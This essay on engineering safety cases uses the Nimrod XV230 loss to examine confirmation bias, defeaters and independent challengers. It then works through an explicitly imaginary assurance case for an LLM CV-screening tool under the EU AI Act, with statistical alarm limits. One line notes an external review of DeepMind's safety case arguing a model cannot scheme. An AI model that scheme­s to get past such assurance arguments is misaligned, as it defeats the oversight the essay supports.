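Haddon-Cave blamed much of the failure on a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The American engineer Nancy Leveson thinks safety cases encourage this kind of belief. She criticises the method in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists her criticisms, starting with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

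H73 illustrates this well. An engineer asked to complete the sentence "this hazard is acceptable because" will be glad to find a statement that fuel leaks are improbable, and may well stop there. If asked instead to work out how the aircraft could catch fire, the same engineer will want to know where fuel has leaked before, and will probably phone Kinloss to find out.

Leveson also worries that regulators adopt the outlook of whoever presents the evidence. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

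Other engineers doubt that safety cases are special in this respect. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin asked why the people who check compliance in civil aviation don't suffer badly from the same bias. A message in another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, points out that some companies present the same arguments about the same equipment under both kinds of regime. The sender had noticed no systematic difference in how assessors behaved. These are the impressions of experienced people, and nobody seems to have measured the bias under either regime.

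The Nimrod example supports part of Leveson's argument. The false mitigations went unchallenged because they supported the conclusion everyone expected. But people already believed the aircraft was safe, after 30 years of flying, before the safety case was written, so they might have written an equally complacent hazard analysis. Bias is also a poor explanation for why people signed off reports unread or hid the number of open hazards. The safety case clearly didn't correct the bias, but it's less clear that it caused it, though a finished document must have made the belief harder to question.

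### Arguing from the doubts

One reply to Leveson is to record doubts, called defeaters, in the argument itself. The leak records from 1988 rebut the claim that leaks are improbable. A maintainer's report that nobody compared the fire-protection drawings with the aircraft undercuts the claim that the compartment has a suppression system. Both doubts should stay attached to H73 until someone answers them.

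That would not have been enough on the Nimrod. The company that made the aircraft had already recorded doubt about H73 by marking it "open" and "unclassified", and the project team changed this to "tolerable" without resolving the doubt. So a template also needs a rule that nobody may accept the case while a potentially catastrophic hazard has an unanswered defeater, and that closing a defeater requires new evidence or a change to the aircraft.

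Eliminative argumentation goes further and builds the whole case from doubts. The author starts with the ways in which a claim could be false and tries to rule them out one at a time. For H73 the claim would be that a fuel fire at the duct never destroys the aircraft, and four things have to happen for it to be false:

- Fuel escapes from a coupling, an overflow valve or somewhere else.
- It reaches the compartment.
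- It touches a surface hot enough to ignite it.
- The fire spreads before anyone can put it out.

Ruling out any one of these would prevent the loss of the aircraft. The Nimrod's engineers could not honestly have ruled out any of them. They had leak records, they knew that fuel could get back into the fuselage, the duct had bare sections, and there was no suppression system. The method would also have pointed to the best remedy, which was to shut off the duct in flight. An engineer who tries to rule out every source of fuel may miss one, and the safety case did omit the overflow, but the list of sources matters much less when the duct is off.

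Rushby (2017) says in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that a compelling argument must be "indefeasible", meaning that no further information would overturn it. No author can be sure an argument meets this standard, because there may be doubts that nobody has thought of. Counting the doubts that have been resolved can also mislead. If engineers had ruled out nine of ten ways a Nimrod could catch fire, their progress would have sounded reassuring even if the tenth was H73.

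### Someone whose job is to disagree

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. If so, asking safety-case writers to be more open-minded will achieve little, and having someone else attack the argument makes more sense.

The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case did this, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* credits Leveson with the idea. Reviewers can therefore use her criticism to improve safety cases as well as to argue against them.

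A challenger could have spent a week at Kinloss with the single task of finding a way for fuel to reach hot metal on the Nimrod. A week would probably have been plenty, given the leak records and the bare sections of duct. The ministry should have paid for the time whatever the result, and the challenger should have reported to someone whose budget did not depend on the aircraft staying in service. A template can make reviewers show that they have read the case by requiring a written list of objections with page references, which QinetiQ could not have produced, and the author's answer to each.

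### What Haddon-Cave proposed

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he has called "invaluable tools in modern risk management", but rename them "risk cases" to remind their writers that they are managing risk and should not assume safety. Each type of aircraft would have one risk case, kept up to date throughout its life and supported by a single register of risks. The risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on paperwork.

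For H73, the new name would change the sentence at the top of the page from "The Nimrod is safe", which encourages a list of reassurances, to "The risk of fire beside the duct is under control", which makes readers ask what controls it. In 2004, almost nothing controlled that risk. The proposal to give front-line operators and maintainers a major role would probably have helped even more, because they could have corrected the table above in an afternoon.

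Haddon-Cave's proposal to stop outsourcing is more debatable. He wanted the regulator and the armed services to write and maintain the risk cases themselves, and the regulator to own them. This would have put the work closer to people who knew the aircraft, but a regulator that owns a risk case has less reason to find fault with it. He also insists that regulation must be independent of operation. The simplest way to keep the work close to the aircraft and the regulator independent is for the operator to write the case and for a regulator that took no part in writing it to challenge it.

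The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations and, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009), announced a new military aviation authority that December. The name "risk case" didn't last, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual uses the term "Air System Safety Cases" instead. According to the manual, these are "all too often" just stores of evidence with no coherent argument. A report that the Authority commissioned in 2016, seven years after the review, recommended making them argument-based.

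### Do assurance cases work?

The Nimrod is not enough to answer this question, because it is one failure and nobody knows how many fires other safety cases have prevented. The design flaws also existed for years before the safety case, so XV230 might have burned even if nobody had written one.

Research hasn't settled the question either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have all worked on safety cases for years, find many claims about their benefits, some plausible objections and little empirical evidence. They think confirmation bias is a credible danger, but reject the objection that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. (The Nimrod's was written more than 30 years after the aircraft was designed.) They also note that one could ask the same questions about any other safety activity.

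The most systematic attempt to collect the evidence was done for NASA. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases from a range of fields and reviewed methods for evaluating them. In a 2017 follow-up, they surveyed more than 50 publications, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and sorted the results into seven claimed benefits, with evidence for and against each. The follow-up is a good guide to what users believe assurance cases do, but it did not compare accident rates, or even the number of faults found, in similar projects with and without an assurance case.

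Other studies have the same limitation. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who averaged 16 years in systems assurance, 14 of whom had written assurance cases. Interviews like these can explain what makes experts confident, as the people who signed off the Nimrod were, but not whether their confidence is justified.

The closest thing to a test of argument patterns is a case study, *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015). The researchers gave people who had never seen an assurance case a lecture of about an hour on the notation and several ready-made patterns. The patterns led them to well-structured arguments about matters such as reliability and faults. The researchers had no good pattern for how a system changes over time, and finding evidence was the hardest part, because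 the participants had made claims for which they had prepared no evidence. The study can't show that the arguments would have been worse without the patterns. Good structure also doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, and the problem with the Nimrod safety case was mostly its evidence.

Methods for calculating confidence have even less evidence to support them. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, their inventors usually present one example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, and rarely run a controlled experiment or check the method against past experience.

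Researchers could test whether templates help reviewers by planting one serious error, such as a reference to a suppression system that does not exist, in each of several sound safety cases and randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without a template. If reviewers found 40% of the errors without a template and 60% with one, the experiment would need about 95 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations could spare that many experienced people, though fewer would be needed if each reviewed several cases. Until someone runs such an experiment, the argument for templates rests on experience and common sense.

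### What a template would have changed

Some of the Nimrod's failures are of a kind that a good template prevents, but people under pressure could get around most of its entries:

| Failure | Entry that could have caught it | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open hazards at handover | No acceptance while a catastrophic hazard is open or unclassified | Someone reclassifies it as "tolerable" |
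| A suppression system that did not exist | A dated inspection by a Kinloss engineer, with photographs | The inspector copies the drawing |
| An invented leak rate | The number of leaks from maintenance records, with a limit | The records are incomplete |
| A duct rupture that changed nothing | Any rupture reopens every claim about the duct | Nobody tells the owner of the safety case |
| Unread reports | Written objections and answers before sign-off | The objections are trivial |

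A template would not have stopped BAE Systems from concealing the number of open hazards. But if the template had required the total on the front page, the company would have had to make a false statement rather than leave a misleading impression, and people are more reluctant to do that. A template also would not have given the project team more time. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20%, and according to the review, airworthiness suffered.

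A bad template could have made the Nimrod safety case worse. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, warned in January 2008 that safety cases can become routine through reuse, with authors forcing the issues into a previously accepted structure. The Military Aviation Authority repeats the warning in its manual and labels its sample argument "not intended as a template". A standard box marked "fire detection and suppression" would have encouraged the same false entry that the safety case contained, and a completed template would have looked more convincing than the blanks that BAE Systems left.

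Using the same form for every hazard also spreads attention too evenly. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases gave minor hazards the same treatment as catastrophic ones. With 100 hazards treated equally, H73 would have received about 1% of the effort. *DesCert* (2022) makes the related point that the Nimrod's safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and ignition apart outside the engines.

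The layout also matters. A template with separate branches for the fuel system, the hot-air system and refuelling would have had no place for a danger that involved all three. To cover such a danger, it would need a branch for each compartment of the aircraft, listing what could leak into the compartment and what in it could start a fire.

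## A template worked through for a recruitment system

The branches of a template for CV-screening software should follow the ways a qualified applicant can miss out on an interview. The template below is an illustration, and the hospital group, vendor and figures in it are imaginary.

The vendor sells a tool that scores CVs against a job advert and ranks the applicants. From 2028 a large public hospital group uses it to fill administrative jobs, for which about 10,000 people apply every month. About 2,000 of them reach the shortlist. Recruiters can move people up the ranking, and the 8,000 who stay below the cut-off get a rejection.

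### What can go wrong

The tool is high-risk because Annex III of the AI Act covers recruitment and selection. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, counts ranking tools as high-risk even if recruiters can override the scores, because the scores are still a primary input to the decision. Software that only sorts CVs into a searchable database is exempt. The Commission consulted on draft classification guidelines in summer 2026 (McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*).

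In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on pairs of CVs in which one applicant was clearly better qualified. They started from a CV that met exactly the requirements of a real job advert, then removed some required qualifications or added some that the employer merely preferred. When the CVs differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better one in 83% to 90% of pairs, and GPT-4o mini in only 50% to 59%. When they differed by three, GPT-5 reached 98% to 99%. Most errors were refusals to choose, which do little damage if a recruiter then looks at both CVs. On real CVs from an internet forum, the models scored nine points lower on average. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current tools, but the method still works for testing them.

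Bias may run in an unexpected direction. When Castleman and colleagues forced the models to choose between equally qualified applicants, several selected White men least often, while GPT-5 showed hardly any difference. Removing names from CVs is weak evidence of fairness. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that nine models could infer applicants' sociocultural background perfectly from prominent cues elsewhere in the CV, and differed only when the cues were faint. It also warns that a model's preference for, say, whichever CV comes first can look like bias, so testers should vary the order.

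### The claims and their evidence

The top claim is that applicants for administrative jobs at the hospital group face no unacceptable risk of losing an interview because of the tool. Five claims support it:

- Scope: the group uses the tool only for kinds of job on which the vendor has tested it.
- Accuracy: fewer than 10% of rejections are wrong.
- Fairness: equally qualified applicants of different sex or origin have chances of being shortlisted that differ by less than 3 percentage points.
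- Oversight: recruiters notice at least half of the qualified applicants whom the tool ranks too low.
- Version: the software in use is the software that the vendor tested.

A rejection counts as wrong if two experienced recruiters, who see neither the tool's score nor each other's verdict, both conclude that the applicant should have been shortlisted. Before launch, reviewers found 160 wrong rejections in a random sample of 2,000, or 8%. The true rate is below about 9.1% with 95% confidence.

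An error rate of 8% understates how often the group rejects qualified applicants. It means that 640 of the 8,000 people rejected each month deserved an interview. If 1,600 of the 2,000 people on the shortlist deserve their places, the group is turning away 640 of 2,240 qualified applicants, or 29%. The hospital's board should see both figures, and the same figures for recruiters working without the tool, before it calls the risk acceptable.

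| Claim | Evidence | Owner | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test results for each kind of job on an approved list | Head of recruitment | After 12 months |
| Accuracy | Blind re-review of 2,000 random rejections | Head of recruitment | When the next monthly count is due |
| Fairness | 2,000 pairs of synthetic CVs, alike except for signs of sex or origin | Vendor's head of testing | After 12 months or at a new version |
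| Oversight | 200 planted CVs with scores that are too low; recruiters move up at least 113 | Hospital group's training manager | After 12 months |
| Version | Test report, change plan and logs that name the same version | Vendor's release manager | At the next release |

The second half of the template says what reopens each claim:

| Claim | Trigger | Response | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A manager advertises a kind of job that is not on the list | The tool stays off for that advert | Hospital group's internal auditor |
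| Accuracy | 197 or more wrong rejections in a month | Recruiters read every CV before rejecting anyone | Independent assessor |
| Fairness | A repeat test exceeds the limit, or someone wins a discrimination complaint | The group suspends the tool for the jobs affected | Independent assessor, with staff representatives |
| Oversight | Recruiters move up too few planted CVs in a repeat test | A second recruiter checks rejections | Hospital group's internal auditor |
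| Version | The logs show a version without a test report | The vendor restores the last tested version | Independent assessor |

The Act supplies the outline of each row but few of its contents:

| Claim | What the Act requires | What the template adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Use according to the instructions (Article 26) | The approved list and the block on other adverts |
| Accuracy | Appropriate accuracy (15); monitoring by vendor and employer (72 and 26) | The 10% limit, the blind re-review and the alarm |
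| Fairness | A search for harmful biases (10); a rights impact assessment by public bodies (27) | The measure, the 3-point limit and the repeat tests |
| Oversight | A tool that people can override (14); competent, trained overseers (26) | A test of whether they notice mistakes |
| Version | Technical documentation and logs (11 and 12); a new assessment after a substantial modification (43) | One version number on every piece of evidence |

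The vendor may assess recruitment software itself, so the reviewers come entirely from the template. So do the named owners and the expiry dates.

The accuracy claim depends on the assumption that the blind reviewers can recognise a qualified applicant. The assessor can test this each month by slipping 40 CVs with known answers into the pile, using Castleman and colleagues' method to make them. Hiding the scores also matters because biased recommendations from language models altered people's hiring decisions in a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and others, cited by Castleman and colleagues.

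### Who monitors what

The vendor can compare scores across all its customers but doesn't learn which rejected applicants were qualified. The hospital group can find that out, but only for its own applicants. SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* shows that the vendor may use employers' data for its monitoring, but the Act doesn't explicitly require employers to re-read rejected CVs.

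The vendor can change that by writing the blind re-review into the system's instructions. Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces as amended, requires employers to use and monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions, so the re-review would become part of the employer's legal duty. A vendor worried about scaring off customers may leave it out, and then the re-review will happen only if the employer adopts it voluntarily.

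In this template, the hospital group does the re-review and each month sends the vendor the number of rejections, the number re-reviewed, the number that were wrong, and the software version. The vendor adds up the figures from all customers on the same version. If the group's alarm goes off, the vendor has ten working days to find out whether other customers have the same problem.

### Setting the alarm

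Some months will have more wrong rejections than others by chance, so the group needs a limit that separates bad luck from a real change. Factories do this for defective products with a "p chart", which plots the share of defects in each sample against a limit. If *p* is the normal rate and *n* the number of re-reviews a month, the upper limit in Critical Manufacturing's *Fraction Defective (p)* is:

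limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the monthly result. With a normal rate of 8% and 500 re-reviews:

limit = 0.08 + 3 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) ≈ 0.08 + 3 × 0.0121 ≈ 11.6%

If the true rate rises to 10%, the accuracy claim is no longer true, but only about 11% of months will exceed the limit. Monthly results will scatter around 10% with a standard error of 1.34 points, and the limit is 1.64 points above 10%. The average wait for an alarm is one divided by the monthly chance of an alarm, or about nine months. SAS's *Computing Average Run Lengths for s Charts* applies the same rule to false alarms.

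| Re-reviews a month | Limit | Chance of catching a rise to 10% in any one month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.5% | 2% | More than three years |
| 500 | 11.6% | 11% | Nine months |
| 2,000 | 9.8% | 61% | Less than two months |

At 10%, the hospital group wrongly rejects 160 more people a month than at 8%. That adds up to 1,440 people over nine months. With 2,000 re-reviews a month, the total would be about 260. If each of the two reviewers spends five minutes on a CV, 2,000 re-reviews take 333 hours a month, the work of about two full-time staff. The group would need at least 1,660 re-reviews a month to bring the alarm limit down to 10%. With fewer, a monthly result could be worse than the claim allows without setting off the alarm.

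A cheaper way to speed up detection is to accept more false alarms. shewhartr's *ARL by Monte Carlo simulation*, a guide to statistical software, describes a tension between detecting problems quickly and avoiding false alarms. With a multiplier of three and 500 re-reviews, chance alone sets off the alarm in about one month in 500. With a multiplier of two, the limit falls to 10.4% and the average wait for detection to less than three months, but there will be a false alarm about once every three and a half years. That seems a good trade-off if the first response is only to check a few hundred more CVs. For a response as drastic as suspending the tool, the group should keep the higher limit.

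The group can also pool its results over six months. If the true rate has been 10% throughout, the pooled rate from 3,000 re-reviews will exceed its own limit of 9.5% about 83% of the time. Six separate monthly checks of 500 would raise at least one alarm only about 51% of the time.

*Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* explains that the software estimates the normal rate from the data unless the user specifies one. The group should fix it at 8% so that a slow rise in the error rate doesn't also raise the limit. The statistician Reynolds notes that the calculation also assumes errors are independent. But one badly worded advert could cause 60 wrong rejections at once, so the sample should cover many adverts and the reviewers should record which advert each CV came from.

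### Small employers

If 8% of rejections are wrong, a company that can re-review only 50 a month should expect to find four errors. Six Sigma Material, a training site, recommends exact binomial limits when the expected number of errors is below five, because the simple formula becomes unreliable. The main problem, even with exact limits, is that 50 CVs a month are too few to distinguish an 8% error rate from a 10% one within a reasonable time.

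If forty such companies use the same version of the tool, the vendor can pool their 2,000 re-reviews a month. A software fault that raised every company's error rate to 10% would then show up in less than two months on average.

However, pooling can hide a fault at one company. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* warns that the method doesn't work when some items have a different chance of error from the rest. If one company's rate jumps to 30% because it set up its adverts wrongly, the pooled rate rises only from 8% to about 8.6%, and the pooled alarm has about a 2% chance of going off that month. Small employers therefore need their own charts as well as the pooled one, since the company's own chart, with its limit of 19.5%, would catch the jump 96% of the time.

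Pooling data is harder when checking for fairness. Under Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, employers may exceptionally process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, won't suffice. This is one reason to start with synthetic CVs. Employers also may not pass the sensitive data on to anyone else. Each company could perhaps send the vendor only totals, but with 50 CVs a month, a total of one may identify a person.

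### Three events

| Event | Who acts first | Claims that reopen | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Vendor | Accuracy, fairness, oversight, version | No, if the change stays within a plan that the vendor had assessed; otherwise probably |
| Reviewers find 214 wrong rejections in a month | Hospital group | Accuracy, fairness, oversight | Not because of the breach, but perhaps because of the repair |
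| The group wants to screen nurses | Hospital group | Scope, accuracy, fairness, oversight | Yes, if nursing is outside the assessed purpose |

#### A model update

The supplier of the tool's language model plans to withdraw the model. The vendor should learn of this early, because Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and help the vendor needs. The vendor's change plan, which was part of its first conformity assessment, permits a new language model if tests show with 95% confidence that the tool meets the accuracy and fairness limits.

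The vendor runs the new version on test CVs with known answers, and 168 of 2,000 rejections are wrong. That is 8.4%, with an upper limit of about 9.5%, so the new version passes. Because it also passes the fairness test, the update counts as a planned change and the vendor doesn't need a new conformity assessment. If the fairness gap had been 5 points, the vendor would have had to keep the old model, find another or carry out a new assessment.

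The hospital group gets four weeks' notice and runs both versions on the same 5,000 applications. The results differ for 250, and reviewers read only those to find out quickly whom the update would harm. The group also repeats the oversight test, because the new model's explanations are more fluent and recruiters may question its scores less. The alarm threshold stays at 9.8%, whereas resetting the normal rate to 8.4% would raise the threshold to 10.3%.

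#### A breached limit

In June, reviewers find 214 wrong rejections among 2,000, or 10.7%. The head of recruitment tells the vendor the same day, and recruiters start reading every CV before rejecting anyone. The assessor checks the 40 CVs with known answers and finds that the reviewers are as accurate as before, so the problem is in the tool.

Many applicants have started to use a free CV design that lists qualifications in a side column, which the tool skips. This kind of fault is plausible. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) concerns models that react to a CV's presentation even when the applicant's competence is the same. The fault reopens the question of fairness, because the design may be more popular with some groups than others, and the question of oversight, because the recruiters didn't notice the tool's mistakes.

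The group may also have to suspend the tool under Article 26, but the Act gives no numerical threshold for the level of risk that requires suspension. The template could set one in advance, perhaps an error rate of 12% or any breach of the fairness limit. That threshold wouldn't bind an authority, but managers would find it harder to explain away a month of poor results.

The breach doesn't require a new conformity assessment, since nobody has modified the tool, but the repair might. The vendor can correct the software that reads the CVs and test it under the change plan. The group may be tempted to lower the cut-off in the tool's settings instead, which is faster and would let more people reach the shortlist. CERRE treats a similar adjustment as a borderline case of substantial modification. The vendor should avoid the question by stating in its plan which cut-offs customers may choose,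 with test results for the highest and lowest.

The group then searches its logs for rejected applicants who used the design, has recruiters reread their CVs, and invites the qualified ones to interview if the job is still open. With only 500 re-reviews a month, the alarm would take nine months on average to go off, so an employer that kept its logs for the legal minimum of six months could no longer trace the first applicants it had wrongly rejected. The template should therefore set a longer retention period, as far as data protection law allows.

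#### A new kind of job

In September the group wants to use the tool on an advert for nurses. The advert isn't on the approved list, so the tool stays off. Caution is reasonable because, in Castleman and colleagues' tests, seven of the nine models were worse at picking the better-qualified nurse than the better-qualified software engineer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 94% for software engineers and 86% for nurses.

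The head of recruitment first has to check which purpose the vendor assessed. If that purpose was ranking applicants for hospital jobs in general, ranking nursing applicants is not a new purpose. The group and the vendor still have to test the tool on nursing CVs, because the results for administrative jobs don't support any claim about nurses. The group also has to update its rights impact assessment.

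If the tool was assessed for ranking applicants for administrative jobs, extending it to nursing jobs may well be a substantial modification, although CERRE considers a similar extension unclear. If so, a hospital group that extended the tool without the vendor would become the provider and need its own conformity assessment. The vendor would have to give the group documentation, tell it about known failures and let it test the tool. The amended Article 25 exempts vendors that have ruled out any change into a high-risk system, but that exception doesn't seem to apply to a tool that was high-risk from the start. Asking the vendor to extend its own assessment, and waiting for the result, would be much easier for the group.

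Once the tests are complete, nurses need a separate chart. If they made up a tenth of the sample and 20% of their rejections were wrong, the overall rate would be 9.2%, below the limit of 9.8%, and the alarm would probably not go off. In the meantime, the group could use software to check nurses' registration numbers against the official register. The Commission lists that kind of check as exempt, as long as the software only confirms the credential and staff follow up any problem.
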